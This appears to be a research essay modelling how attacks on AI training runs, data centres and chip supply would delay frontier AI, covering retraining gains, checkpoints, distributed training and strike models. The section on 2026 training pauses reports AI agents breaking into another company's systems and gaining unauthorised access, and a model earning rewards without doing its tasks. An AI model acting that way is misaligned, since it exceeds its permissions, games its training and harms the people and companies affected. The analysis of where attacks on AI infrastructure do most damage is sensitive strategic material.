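Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that a model's capability, C, depends on its training computation, F, as follows:

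C = k log F + b

Here k is the benefit of more computation and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that shared a recipe, and found enough data for three families, all from Meta's Llama series. The average was 0.168. They then used this average to calculate b for every other model, and among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 a year, which is e^(0.297/0.168), where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The range for this factor is 1 to 50, because it depends heavily on k, and k differed among the three families.

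MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates more directly how fast the training computation needed to reach a given capability level has fallen. For each of several levels, it fits a line through the models that reached the level with less computation than any before them. The median across the levels is a 16-fold fall per year. An average that gives more weight to levels with better data is about 60-fold.

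Estimates for individual levels in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* range from 2× to 30,000× a year, often based on a handful of models. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained with the tests in mind, which makes progress look faster than it is. Aaron Scher, who wrote the paper, estimates about 20× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 200×.

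In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of running models, not training them. They found that the price of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, which any company can host, to remove the effect of competition on prices, and adjusted for the falling price of hardware. That left a factor of about 3 a year for better methods. A model that is cheap to run isn't necessarily cheap to train, so this is only an indirect check on the cost of a second attempt. But according to MIRI, a 2024 paper led by Ho also found a factor of 3 a year for pretraining between 2012 and 2023.

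More recent attempts to combine the evidence still give different results. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 a year, including post-training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates, focusing mainly on the cost of running models, and got about 2.5.

The right rate for a second attempt depends on whether the developer was ahead of its competitors or behind them. MIRI measures catch-up, meaning how quickly others reach a level that someone has already reached. Those who are catching up can train on the leading model's outputs, and they know that the goal is achievable. A developer whose unfinished model would have been the best in the world has no better model to learn from, so one of the lower rates probably applies. A developer that was already behind could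 gain much more.

### Adding the gain to the delay formula

The retraining gain, e, is the factor by which better methods have cut the computation needed to redo the work. With it, the formula becomes:

D = H + (T − s)/(r·e) − (T − t)

If the developer restarts from scratch, s is zero. If methods improve by a factor g each year and the developer restarts n days after the first run began, e is g^(n/365).

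For the attack on day 90 that destroys all the work but leaves the machines intact, a factor of 3 a year makes e equal to 3^(90/365), or about 1.31. The full run now takes 100/1.31, or about 76 days, whereas the developer had only 10 days left before the attack. The delay is therefore 66 days instead of 90, and the extra training costs $318 million instead of $432 million. The next table repeats the calculation for other rates.

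| Yearly factor | Source | e after 90 days | Delay if attacked on day 90 | Delay if attacked on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No improvement | 1.00 | 90 days | 10 days |
| 3 | Gundlach and colleagues | 1.31 | 66 days | 7 days |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 1.56 | 54 days | 5 days |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 1.76 | 47 days | 4 days |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 1.98 | 40 days | 3 days |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 2.74 | 26 days | None |

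Better methods shorten the delay after both attacks, but the late attack still causes a far longer delay at every rate. At a factor of 60, the developer attacked on day 10 would finish slightly earlier than planned. That would mean that even without an attack, it should have abandoned its run and started again, which is a reason to doubt that a leading developer can use improvements nearly that fast.

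The gain is much larger after a long outage, because methods keep improving while the developer waits. If an attack on day 90 puts the machines out of action for a year, and methods improve by a factor of 3 a year, e reaches 3.9 and training the model again from the start takes only 25 days. The project finishes 380 days late. With a checkpoint from day 90, it would finish 365 days late, which is 15 days sooner.

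An early checkpoint may be useless after a long outage. If a year's outage begins on day 10 of a run, finishing that run afterwards would take 90 days, while a new run with better methods would take 32. Starting again would therefore cut the delay from 365 days to 307. This assumes that the developer can adopt improvements made elsewhere, since it had no machines to test its own during the outage.

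Extra machines can shorten the second attempt too. The developer could take them from experiments, which use most of its research computing, or from serving customers. If pausing experiments doubled the speed of the run, r would be 2, and the 66-day delay would shrink to 28 days. Large developers increasingly have this option. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* notes that available computing has grown relative to the size of single runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, about a hundred times the cost of the run in the example.

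### When the second attempt is not cheaper

The developer gains from a new recipe only if it works at full scale. Many improvements look good in small tests but not in large runs, according to Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5 and is cited by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* finds that some other improvements help only with more computation, and have little effect or even do harm at small scale. Small experiments therefore can't fully settle whether a new recipe is better, whereas the old one has already worked for 90 days.

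Suppose the developer tries the new recipe and, if it fails, discovers this after 30 days and goes back to the old one. The delay is 66 days if the new recipe works and 120 if it fails, compared with 90 if the developer repeats the old recipe at once. Trying the new recipe gives a shorter average delay if its chance of failure is below about 44%.

There may also be no useful improvement to adopt. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without well-known innovations. Most of the innovations cut the computation needed by less than half, and together they saved less than their separate effects would suggest. Two changes accounted for 88% of the gains the study could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. One was the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and the other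 was a better balance between model size and data. The study extrapolated its figures for large models from very small ones. But if progress comes mainly from a few big changes, a typical 90 days may bring none, and e would stay close to 1.

Those two changes also helped more in larger runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that better algorithms may bring little benefit until a developer has enough computing power to use them. A developer that can afford only a smaller second run may not get the gain it would have had at the original size.

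The second attempt can need more computation than the first if the attack destroys the training data. Epoch AI suspects that much of what researchers count as algorithmic progress comes from better data. Leading developers spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks and simulated software in which a model practises and receives scores. An off-site checkpoint contains none of this data. If worse data doubled the computation needed, e would fall from 1.31 to 0.66 and the delay after the attack on day 90 would rise to 143 days.

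A higher price per accelerator-hour can also cancel the saving. At a factor of 3 a year, the second run needs 183 million accelerator-hours after the attack on day 90, which would cost $366 million at $2 an hour. If the shortage after the attack pushes the price above about $2.62, the second run costs more than the $480 million planned for the first. Cheaper chips would offset only part of such an increase. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, which is only about 10% over 90 days.

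### A finished model

If an attack on day 100 destroys the only copy of a finished model, the developer has to repeat the whole run, which costs $355 million and, at a factor of 3 a year, causes a delay of 74 days. If there is a complete copy at another site, the developer doesn't have to retrain the model, but the attack can still interrupt services and delay the next model. A model that serves customers usually has copies at several sites, but one used only by the developer's own staff may still be at a single site.

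If every copy of a released model were lost, its users would still have its outputs, and a developer could train another model on them. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens of output are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ability to a smaller model. A version with 32 billion parameters scored close to the original on a mathematics test (94.3% against 97.3%) but fell further behind on graduate-level science questions (62.1% against 71.5%). The developer would recover part of the lost model's ability this way, and would probably still need to do its own reinforcement learning to recover the rest.

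## How does the structure of a project change the loss?

So far, the 100-day example has been a single training run at a single site. A developer can also train a chain of models, each starting from the last, or spread one run over several sites. A company or country can pay for several independent projects. These choices determine how much work and computing power one attack can destroy, and whether a late attack does more harm than an early one.

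The table compares the delays in days under three assumptions: an attack destroys every machine and file at one site, the developer needs 180 days to get equally fast machines running, and the developer has no backups except the copies its way of working produces.

| Structure | Attacked on day 10 | Attacked on day 50 | Attacked on day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run at one site | 190 | 230 | 270 |
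| Four 25-day stages at one site, with each finished model also stored elsewhere | 190 | 180 | 195 |
| One run over four sites, each holding a different quarter of the model | 190 | 230 | 270 |
| One run over four sites, each holding a full copy of the model | 30 | 17 | 3 |
| Four independent full-size projects, with the second 30 days behind the first | 30 | 30 | 30 |

An attack on a single run at one site destroys all the work done so far, so each day the attacker waits adds a day to the delay. In the chain, the developer repeats only the work done since the last finished model, and the delay rises and falls within each stage.

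If each of the four sites has a full copy of the model and an attack destroys one site, the other three continue training at three-quarters of the original speed. With M equal sites, the delay is the number of days left in the run divided by M − 1, so a later attack causes a shorter delay. If each site holds a different quarter of the model, the surviving three-quarters are useless without the rest, and the developer is no better off than with one site.

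For the independent projects, the table shows how long an attack on the leader delays the first project to finish. That delay can't exceed 30 days, because the second project is 30 days behind the leader. It could be shorter if a government moved the remaining computing power into one project. But if each project has a different owner, the attacked one is still delayed by the full amount in the first row.

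### What a finished model saves

A chain limits the loss from a late attack because each finished model is a saved stage. With 25-day stages, an attack destroys at most 25 days of training, however many stages the developer has completed.

An off-site checkpoint every 25 days would save the same work, but developers often already have copies of a finished model elsewhere. They have also tested that model, which makes it a safer starting point if someone has secretly damaged later training, and they can keep selling it while they repeat the lost stage.

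In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing GPT-6 Astra for release while holding back some larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If an attack had destroyed only the work on those future versions, OpenAI could still have released Astra.

The protection is weaker when a developer pretrains a new base model from random parameters. The developer may use experience and training data from the older model, but the new run doesn't build on that model's parameters, so an attack can destroy as much work as it could in any other single run.

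### How reinforcement learning shifts the loss

Even a project that produces one model usually has two stages, because reinforcement learning starts from the finished base model. The next table shows the days of training lost in a 100-day project with one pretraining run and one reinforcement learning run. The developer stores a copy of the base model off-site as soon as it is finished, but keeps no other off-site copy.

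| Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Work lost on day 45 | Work lost on day 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 10 days | 45 days | 5 days |
| 50 days | 50 days | 45 days | 45 days |
| 20 days | 80 days | 25 days | 75 days |

When pretraining takes 90 days, the worst moment for an attack is just before the base model is finished. As reinforcement learning takes a larger share, more of the unsaved work lies near the end. The maximum loss is smallest, at 50 days, when pretraining and reinforcement learning take equal time. A developer with a long reinforcement learning run can reduce the loss by finishing and storing intermediate versions.

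Developers also have to repeat reinforcement learning when it teaches a model the wrong thing. In February 2026, Anthropic threw away three days of this training on its Mythos Preview model, which had begun to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company resumed from a checkpoint from before the behaviour began and changed the training tasks. Three days would cost $14.4 million in the 100-day example, far less than repeating the whole stage.

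### How training across sites works

In conventional training, the groups of chips that hold copies of the model average their gradients after every step, so that all the copies change in the same way. For a model with a trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, every group must send 2 terabytes per step. At one step every 20 seconds, roughly the pace of Meta's large run, this requires a connection of 800 gigabits a second, which is much easier to provide between neighbouring buildings than between distant cities.

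DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a method that lets sites exchange results less often. One round goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains on its own share of the data for a fixed number of steps, such as 100, without waiting for the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved since the start of the round.
4. The sites average these movements, and a second optimizer uses the average to update the starting parameters. It also takes account of earlier rounds, so a parameter that keeps moving in one direction moves further.
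5. Every site replaces its parameters with the updated ones and begins the next round.

If a parameter starts a round at θ and ends it at θ₁ to θ_M on the M sites, the average movement is:

(1/M) × [(θ₁ − θ) + … + (θ_M − θ)]

For example, a parameter may start at 0.50 and reach 0.52, 0.54, 0.50 and 0.56 at four sites. The average change is 0.03, so simple averaging would give 0.53. If the parameter also rose in earlier rounds, the second optimizer may raise it slightly above 0.53. With 100 steps in each round, the average data rate for the trillion-parameter model falls from 800 gigabits a second to 8.

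In principle, this method can cope with the loss of a site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a review of the field, finds that training still works when only some of the copies take part in an exchange. But the original DiLoCo waits for all of them, so one missing site can stop the run. The method in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) avoids this by not requiring all the sites to agree exactly. A missed exchange then makes the copies differ a little more but doesn't stop training.

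*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's solution, which divides the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one piece at each step while training continues. A central program, the synchroniser, collects updates from whichever groups of chips are available. It waits briefly for slower groups and gives more weight to updates from groups that have processed more data. If a group fails, the synchroniser leaves it out until it can rejoin, much as in Meta's system.

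The synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors, is a weak point because the design relies on it to keep working when a group of accelerators fails. If an attack destroyed it, the sites could continue separately for a while, but their copies of the model would drift apart until the developer replaced the synchroniser.

Sharing results also spreads hidden damage. If someone secretly corrupts training at one site, the next exchange passes part of the damage to the others. Independent projects don't have this problem unless they share the corrupted data or program.

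### Scale and efficiency

*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reports that, by late 2025, researchers had used DiLoCo and its variants to train models of up to 10 billion parameters, with up to 500 times less communication than conventional training. It also notes that researchers had done little to test the models on practical tasks after fine-tuning. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The links between the regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections between data centres can provide.

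These models are small by frontier standards. OpenAI trained Astra, in its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate data-centre project, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Meta's tests with about 100,000 GPUs, described earlier, show that a large run can continue without one group of machines, but Meta's buildings are close together.

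Douillard and colleagues ran experiments on the order of a thousand chips, then simulated failures to estimate the efficiency of much larger runs. They assumed that each chip fails once a year on average. With 1.2 million simulated chips in eight groups, their system spent 88% of the cluster's time on useful training, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can also drop failed chips. With 150,000 simulated chips, the figures were 98% and 88%.

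The models were about as good as those from conventional training. One with 5 billion parameters, trained with simulated failures among 1.2 million chips, averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 for a conventionally trained model without failures. The results held for models with up to 9 billion parameters, and Douillard and colleagues found that the method did not harm post-training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* cites evidence that methods of this kind work better as models grow, and sometimes beat conventional training. If so, spreading out a run might reduce efficiency only slightly, but nobody has shown this publicly for a trillion-parameter model.

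### Needing every site

A developer may spread a training run across several sites because no single site has enough power or chips. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* lists energy and infrastructure limits among the reasons for distributed training. Such a developer probably plans to use every machine at every site, so it has several sites but no spare capacity.

The effect of losing a site depends on the software and the deadline. If the run can continue on fewer machines, losing one of four sites early adds about a month, as in the table. If the software needs every site, or each site holds a different part of the model, training stops. Even when the software can run on fewer sites, a developer that has to finish on time may need all of them.

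A developer that spreads a run across several sites for redundancy needs enough machines to continue without one of them. To keep 100,000 accelerators working after the loss of one of four equal sites, the developer needs 133,333 in total. The remaining sites also need the model, the data and the program.

### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped part of its training in response. Anthropic also paused some training after its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. These pauses are partial evidence of how a large developer copes when it can't continue its most important runs.

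OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run until 28 August. It continued smaller training runs and evaluations in the meantime (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI stressed in its newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, that this was not a pause on all research, training or customer-facing products.

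Computing power can move easily between projects, as it did after a later restriction at OpenAI. On 7 August, the company tightened security around Astra because of the model's possible cyber capabilities. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in the following week, the GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the comparison, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

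OpenAI said it had nevertheless delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its security work. It began releasing Astra on 3 September. The length of the delay is unclear because OpenAI had no clear public release date when Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the restrictions.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. By late October, OpenAI had released another model, GPT-6.1 Terra (Willison, 2026).

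Anthropic paused training of unreleased models in its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August, it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, but some environments were still on hold until they could be reviewed or better monitored. Anthropic doesn't mention a delayed release in its account.

An attack could do far more harm than these pauses because the developer could lose its machines as well as time. In the 100-day example, a two-week pause frees $67 million worth of computing. If other projects use 85% of it, only about $10 million worth stands idle. If an attack destroys the accelerators, the developer can't reassign them to other projects. A developer that plans a pause can also save its work first, choose a convenient time to stop and decide when to restart.

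OpenAI's sudden shutdown of a training service on 20 July was closer to an attack, because it followed the discovery that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported expert estimates that the investigation also used $4 million to $15 million of computing.

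OpenAI's new monitoring continued to use computing after training resumed. OpenAI estimated the amount at roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models. If a developer takes that computing from its training machines, its relative speed stays below 1 even though every machine has survived.

### What redundancy costs

A developer with more sites needs a smaller share of spare machines to cover the loss of one site. The next table gives the cost for a run that needs 100,000 accelerators at $2 an hour.

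| Equal sites | Extra accelerators needed to lose one site without slowing down | Cost if they stand idle for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100,000 | $480 million |
| 4 | 33,333 | $160 million |
| 8 | 14,286 | $69 million |

The cost is lower if the spare machines do other work that the developer can interrupt. Douillard and colleagues tested a system that borrows machines when they become available. When borrowing doubled the number of machines for part of a small run, the run finished in 75% of the original time. Conventional training took 102% of the original time because adding machines and communicating with them took extra time.

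Replacement machines may not match the old ones, and conventional training runs only as fast as the slowest machine. In a test that mixed two types of TPU, the machines did useful work 84% of the time when training waited for every group. With Google's flexible waiting period, this rose to 100%, and the model was about as good. A developer already using such a system could therefore train on a wider range of machines after an attack.

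Each site also needs guards, secure networks and trusted staff, and may hold another copy of the model that someone could steal. Suppose each of four sites has an independent 1% chance of being destroyed during the run. If the run needs all four, the chance of a stoppage is about 4%, roughly four times what it would be at one site. If any three are enough, the run stops only if at least two are destroyed, and the chance of that is about 0.06%. But attacks may not be independent, as the strikes on Yandex showed.

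Running four independent full-size projects costs even more, $1.92 billion instead of $480 million for one. Splitting the original 100,000 accelerators among four projects avoids that expense, but each project would then need 400 days to complete the same run. A single project that used all the accelerators, lost everything on day 90 and waited 180 days for new machines would still finish sooner, on day 370.

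### Shared code and people

Extra sites give little protection if they all depend on the same software. The service that OpenAI shut down on 20 July provided isolated environments, called containers, for its training work. Closing it delayed reinforcement learning even though the accelerators were still there. OpenAI has since been removing potentially vulnerable shared services.

A shared set of training tasks can also delay several runs. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month while it rebuilt the software behind them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and put those back only after fixing them. A developer can reduce this dependence by maintaining separate versions, but then has to test and update each one.

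Projects with different owners may also share software, so a single flaw can affect several of them at once, even if they have never exchanged files. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a security flaw in Brotli, a free data-compression tool that many programs use, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Experienced staff are harder to duplicate than software. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, model competition between states and treat skilled workers as a resource that countries can build up only slowly and at high cost. Their model is conceptual and doesn't estimate how long it takes to replace a particular team. But if only a few engineers can restart a run, adding sites doesn't remove the project's dependence on them.

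Staff can also become unavailable without leaving the company. During Anthropic's security drive in the spring, about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left pretraining or reinforcement learning to help. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. After an attack on one site, a developer might have to move people in the same way, which would slow its work at other sites.

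## When does an early attack cause the longer delay?

A late attack on a single training run can destroy months of work, but no more than the run has done so far. A country's whole AI effort goes on for years and uses more chips every month. An attack on that effort can take away chips that developers already have or keep them from getting chips they were counting on later. In Delaney's summary of the argument for MAIM, the threat extends well beyond a single run to strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that frontier training needs.

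The closest study of such attacks is a 2026 model of military strikes on AI computing in the United States and China (the strike model). It estimates how much later each country would reach a very advanced level of AI if it lost a given share of its computing.

### How the strike model works

Each target in the strike model is a level of effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the quality of the methods. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* quotes the usual definition, the increase in scale a developer would need to match an AI model's performance without any innovation. If better methods halve the computation a task requires, a developer with the same chips has twice the effective compute. The strike model uses two targets from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, one corresponding to a superhuman AI researcher and the other to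 superintelligence.

The model then forecasts how much computing each country will have. It takes world growth from an existing forecast and uses Epoch AI's data to divide the total among countries and sites. China starts with about 14% of the world's AI computing. The model lowers this to 9% by the date of the attack, on the assumption that the United States will have partly closed off legal imports, smuggling and remote access to foreign chips.

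The third part is a model of software progress, also from the AI Futures Project. More computing lets researchers run more experiments and, increasingly, run AI systems that design and test ideas themselves. A country that loses chips therefore has less computing for training and improves its methods more slowly.

Finally, the model removes some of the computing, recalculates both kinds of progress and compares the new date for each target with the old one. The author varied the share destroyed, whether the attack also hit chip production, whether it continued, and whether the government then gave most of the surviving computing to one company.

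### What it finds

| What the attack removes | Effect on the date of the target |
|---|---|
| 50% to 90% of installed computing, once | Very little |
| Chip production only | A peak delay nearly ten times as long if the attack comes early, but little near the end |
| Both | A peak delay not much longer than for chip production alone, but later attacks still work |
| Both, and then 90% of the new computing each month | The longest delays |

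No attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. The author suggests thinking of extensive attacks in general as causing a delay of roughly one to five years.

Destroying installed machines achieves little because, on current trends, a country adds more computing each year than it did the year before, and newer chips are also faster. Even a loss of 90% soon becomes small compared with the computing added since the attack.

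Stopping chip production removes that future supply, and production is unusually concentrated. Epoch AI notes that most AI chips come from East Asia and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. One assumption in the strike model is that losing a few factories would probably eliminate more than 90% of new computing for years. But a country close to its target has already installed most of the chips it needs, so losing future ones causes little delay.

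An attack on shared factories also delays more than one country. TSMC mainly supplies American companies, but China depends heavily on foreign chips too. The model's author therefore expects that China would damage its own expansion if it attacked the American supply chain. Such an attack may delay the rival for a long time without much improving the attacker's relative position.

### Installed chips and future chips

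A simple example, separate from the strike model, shows how the effect of an attack's timing depends on what the attack removes. Suppose a country's computing power doubles every year, and better methods cut the computation it needs by a factor of 3 a year, which is one of the lower estimates in the discussion of retraining. Its effective compute then grows sixfold a year. The table gives the delay in months for attacks at three distances from the target. "Stops new chips" means that no new chips arrive for two years, after which deliveries continue from where they left off.

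| Attack | 3 years before the target | 1 year before | 3 months before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys 90% of installed chips | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Stops new chips for two years | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Does both | 11 | 17 | 22 |
| Destroys 90% of installed chips and 90% of all later ones | 15 | 15 | 15 |

In the first row, a country with 100 units of computing loses 90 of them. If the target is three years away, the country will have 710 units by then instead of 800, a gap it closes in about three weeks. If the target is one year away, the country will have 110 units instead of 200 and will need another three months.

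In the second row, an attack three years before the target sets the country's computing back by two years of growth, a factor of 4. The country needs nine months to make that up at its normal rate of growth in effective compute. If the attack comes three months before the target, the country needs only 1.6 times its current effective compute to reach it. Better methods alone supply that in about five months, so the target slips by two months.

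An early attack causes the longer delay if it stops new chips, and a late one does if it destroys chips already in use. When one attack does both, a late attack causes the longer delay in the example, because the country then has only a tenth of its machines and no deliveries for two years. In the strike model, however, a combined attack loses some of its effect near the end, though more slowly than an attack on production alone. A likely reason is that software progress speeds up in the strike model as AI systems take over research, while in the example it stays at a factor of 3.

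In the last row, the country always has a tenth of the computing it planned, so the delay is the same at every date. To achieve this, an attacker would have to keep striking past the target date, which is a much larger undertaking than a single attack.

None of these figures includes lost training. The strike model has no checkpoints, and its attacks can't undo improvements in methods that researchers have already made. In the single-run formula, by contrast, a late attack causes a longer delay mainly because completed work is lost. If a country also lost every copy of a 90-day run, the delay would grow by up to three months. That is significant compared with the delays in the first row, but small compared with a halt in chip production that lasts years. When the work survives but the machines are slower, the early attack causes the longer delay in the single-run formula too.

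### Concentrating the surviving computing

A government can respond to an attack by taking computing from other users and giving it to the leading AI project. In the strike model, the leading company receives 90% of the surviving computing and of any computing built later, and uses all of it for research and training. Before the attack, it used 37% of its computing to serve customers.

This nearly cancels the effect of the combined attack on installed chips and production. Suppose the leading company has 20 of the country's 100 units of computing and uses 37% of them to serve customers, leaving 12.6 units for research. If an attack destroys 80 of the country's units and the government gives the company 90% of the remaining 20, the company has 18 units for research, more than before the attack. On these assumptions, an attack has to destroy more than 86% of the country's computing to leave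 the leading project with less than it had.

If the attack stops chip production but leaves installed machines alone, concentrating computing may speed up the leading project. The company's research computing rises from 12.6 units to 90, about seven times as much. If it had instead doubled every year, reaching 90 units would have taken nearly three years. An example from the strike model is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, meant to slow American AI, that frightens the American government into concentrating its computing.

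But the model assumes that concentration happens in the same month as the attack. A government would need legal authority to take the machines, and companies would have to move their data and customers off them. A national reorganisation would probably take longer than Yandex's recovery, since Yandex controlled all its sites and had rehearsed.

The machines may also be less useful than their number suggests, because chips scattered across dozens of cities could run experiments or AI research assistants but wouldn't replace a large training cluster. Meanwhile, hospitals, banks and the armed forces might lose services they rely on.

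The delay also depends on what the government would have done without an attack. If it had already concentrated its computing, or was going to anyway, the attack did not cause the concentration, and the delay reflects the full loss of computing. In the example, a company that held 90 units before the attack and 18 after it would have lost four-fifths of its research computing. A late attack is more likely to hit a country in this position, because a government that expects superintelligence soon has more reason to concentrate its resources.

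### How much depends on the assumptions

The strike model assumes that the defending country spends whatever it takes to keep to its original building plans. Its author expects private investors and insurers to be wary of paying for data centres that an enemy may destroy, so the government would have to supply much of the money.

Suppose that, after losing 90% of its installed chips, the country in the example can afford only half of its planned deliveries. An attack three years before the target then causes a delay of five months instead of one, and an attack three months before the target causes a delay of eight months instead of five. The loss of funding adds more to the early attack's delay, because more of the chips the country needs have yet to arrive. The late attack still causes the longer delay.

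The strike model also assumes that an attack removes only computing and leaves every company's staff, code and experimental results intact. If experienced researchers left after an attack and software progress fell to half its former rate, an attack three years before the target would cause a 16-month delay in the example, even if no chips were lost. An attack three months before the target would cause a delay of a little over one month. Losing people who would have made future improvements therefore makes an early attack cause the longer delay, just as losing future chips does.

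The assumption about software progress is the hardest to check. In the strike model, once AI systems do much of the research, software improves fast enough for a country to make up for lost chips within a few years. The Redwood Research essay considers an extreme version, in which a company has fully automated its AI research and is going as fast as possible. Its author's median guess is that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year, or tenfold every two months.

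If progress at that rate came entirely from better methods and continued on a tenth of the chips, a country could make up for losing 90% of its computing in two months. At a factor of 3 a year, it would need about 25 months. Neither figure is realistic for a country that has lost most of its chips, since it could run fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers, but the comparison shows how much the delay depends on the rate of progress. The Redwood figure is one researcher's speculation, and nobody has yet observed software progress close to that rate. If the acceleration doesn't happen, the strike model's limit of three years for attacks in the final year may not hold.

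Better methods may also help less after an attack. In the strike model, an improvement in methods is equally useful at every scale of computing. If the most important improvements help more in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, a country that had to train on a tenth of its former computing power might lose some of the benefit of its existing methods.

### If progress depends on growth in computing

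*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models what would happen to AI progress if investment in computing slowed. The model excludes the possibility that software could advance rapidly without more chips. The paper does not cover attacks, but a lasting attack on chip production would have a similar effect to a slowdown in investment.

Their measure of progress is the time horizon, which is the length of software task, in the time a human would need, that an AI agent completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and computing also grew at a steady rate. Call the time horizon Y, training computation C and the quality of the methods A. Effective compute is then A × C, and Whitfill and colleagues assume that Y depends on it:

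Y = F(A × C)

Methods improve through experiments, which use an amount of computation E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new improvements get to find as methods get better. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. This rate stays constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so in the long run the growth rate of A is λ/β times the growth rate of E.

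Since the time horizon and computing both grew steadily, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that F is probably a power law, in which Y is proportional to (A × C)^γ. If training and experiments keep their shares of a developer's computing, then:

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of computing

If computing grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

To test the power law, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the methods stayed roughly the same. A single value of γ for both families accounted for about 91% of the variation in the time horizon within each group of results, or 95% after they adjusted for how well each model balanced its size and training data. The evidence comes from only two families, and the gains seemed to level off slightly among the largest models.

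When the formula is applied to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, AI agents would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. An 80% success rate would be delayed by seven years. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen during the slow period.

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for attacks. If an attack permanently cuts the growth rate of computing to a fraction k of what it was, a target that was n years away takes n/k years, and the delay is:

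n × (1/k − 1)

If an attack halves growth, an attack three years before the target delays it by three years, and one three months before delays it by three months. Human researchers can keep working when computing grows more slowly, but this makes little difference. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, with this included, halving the growth of computing would reduce the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The delays get longer if extra computing brings diminishing returns. In their forecast, the date for week-long tasks then slips by seven years instead of two.

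If the growth of computing instead stopped completely for two years, progress in this model would slow and then stop until chip deliveries resumed. The target would be delayed by roughly two years, whether it had been one year away or three. Only a target a few months away might avoid most of the delay, because methods would keep improving for a while before progress stopped. The two-year delay is much longer than the nine months in the earlier example, where methods improve by a factor of 3 a year whether or not new chips arrive.

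Destroying installed machines has a smaller effect in this model if deliveries continue. It reduces the amount of computing without changing its long-run growth rate, so the loss matters less as new chips arrive. The strike model gives the same result for the same reason.

### If computing keeps growing while work stops

Some attacks stop research while data centre construction continues. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a similar case, in which two countries agree to pause AI development but both keep adding chips. The model is about how such an agreement could last, and its numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of real countries. But it shows what happens when work resumes with more computing power than before.

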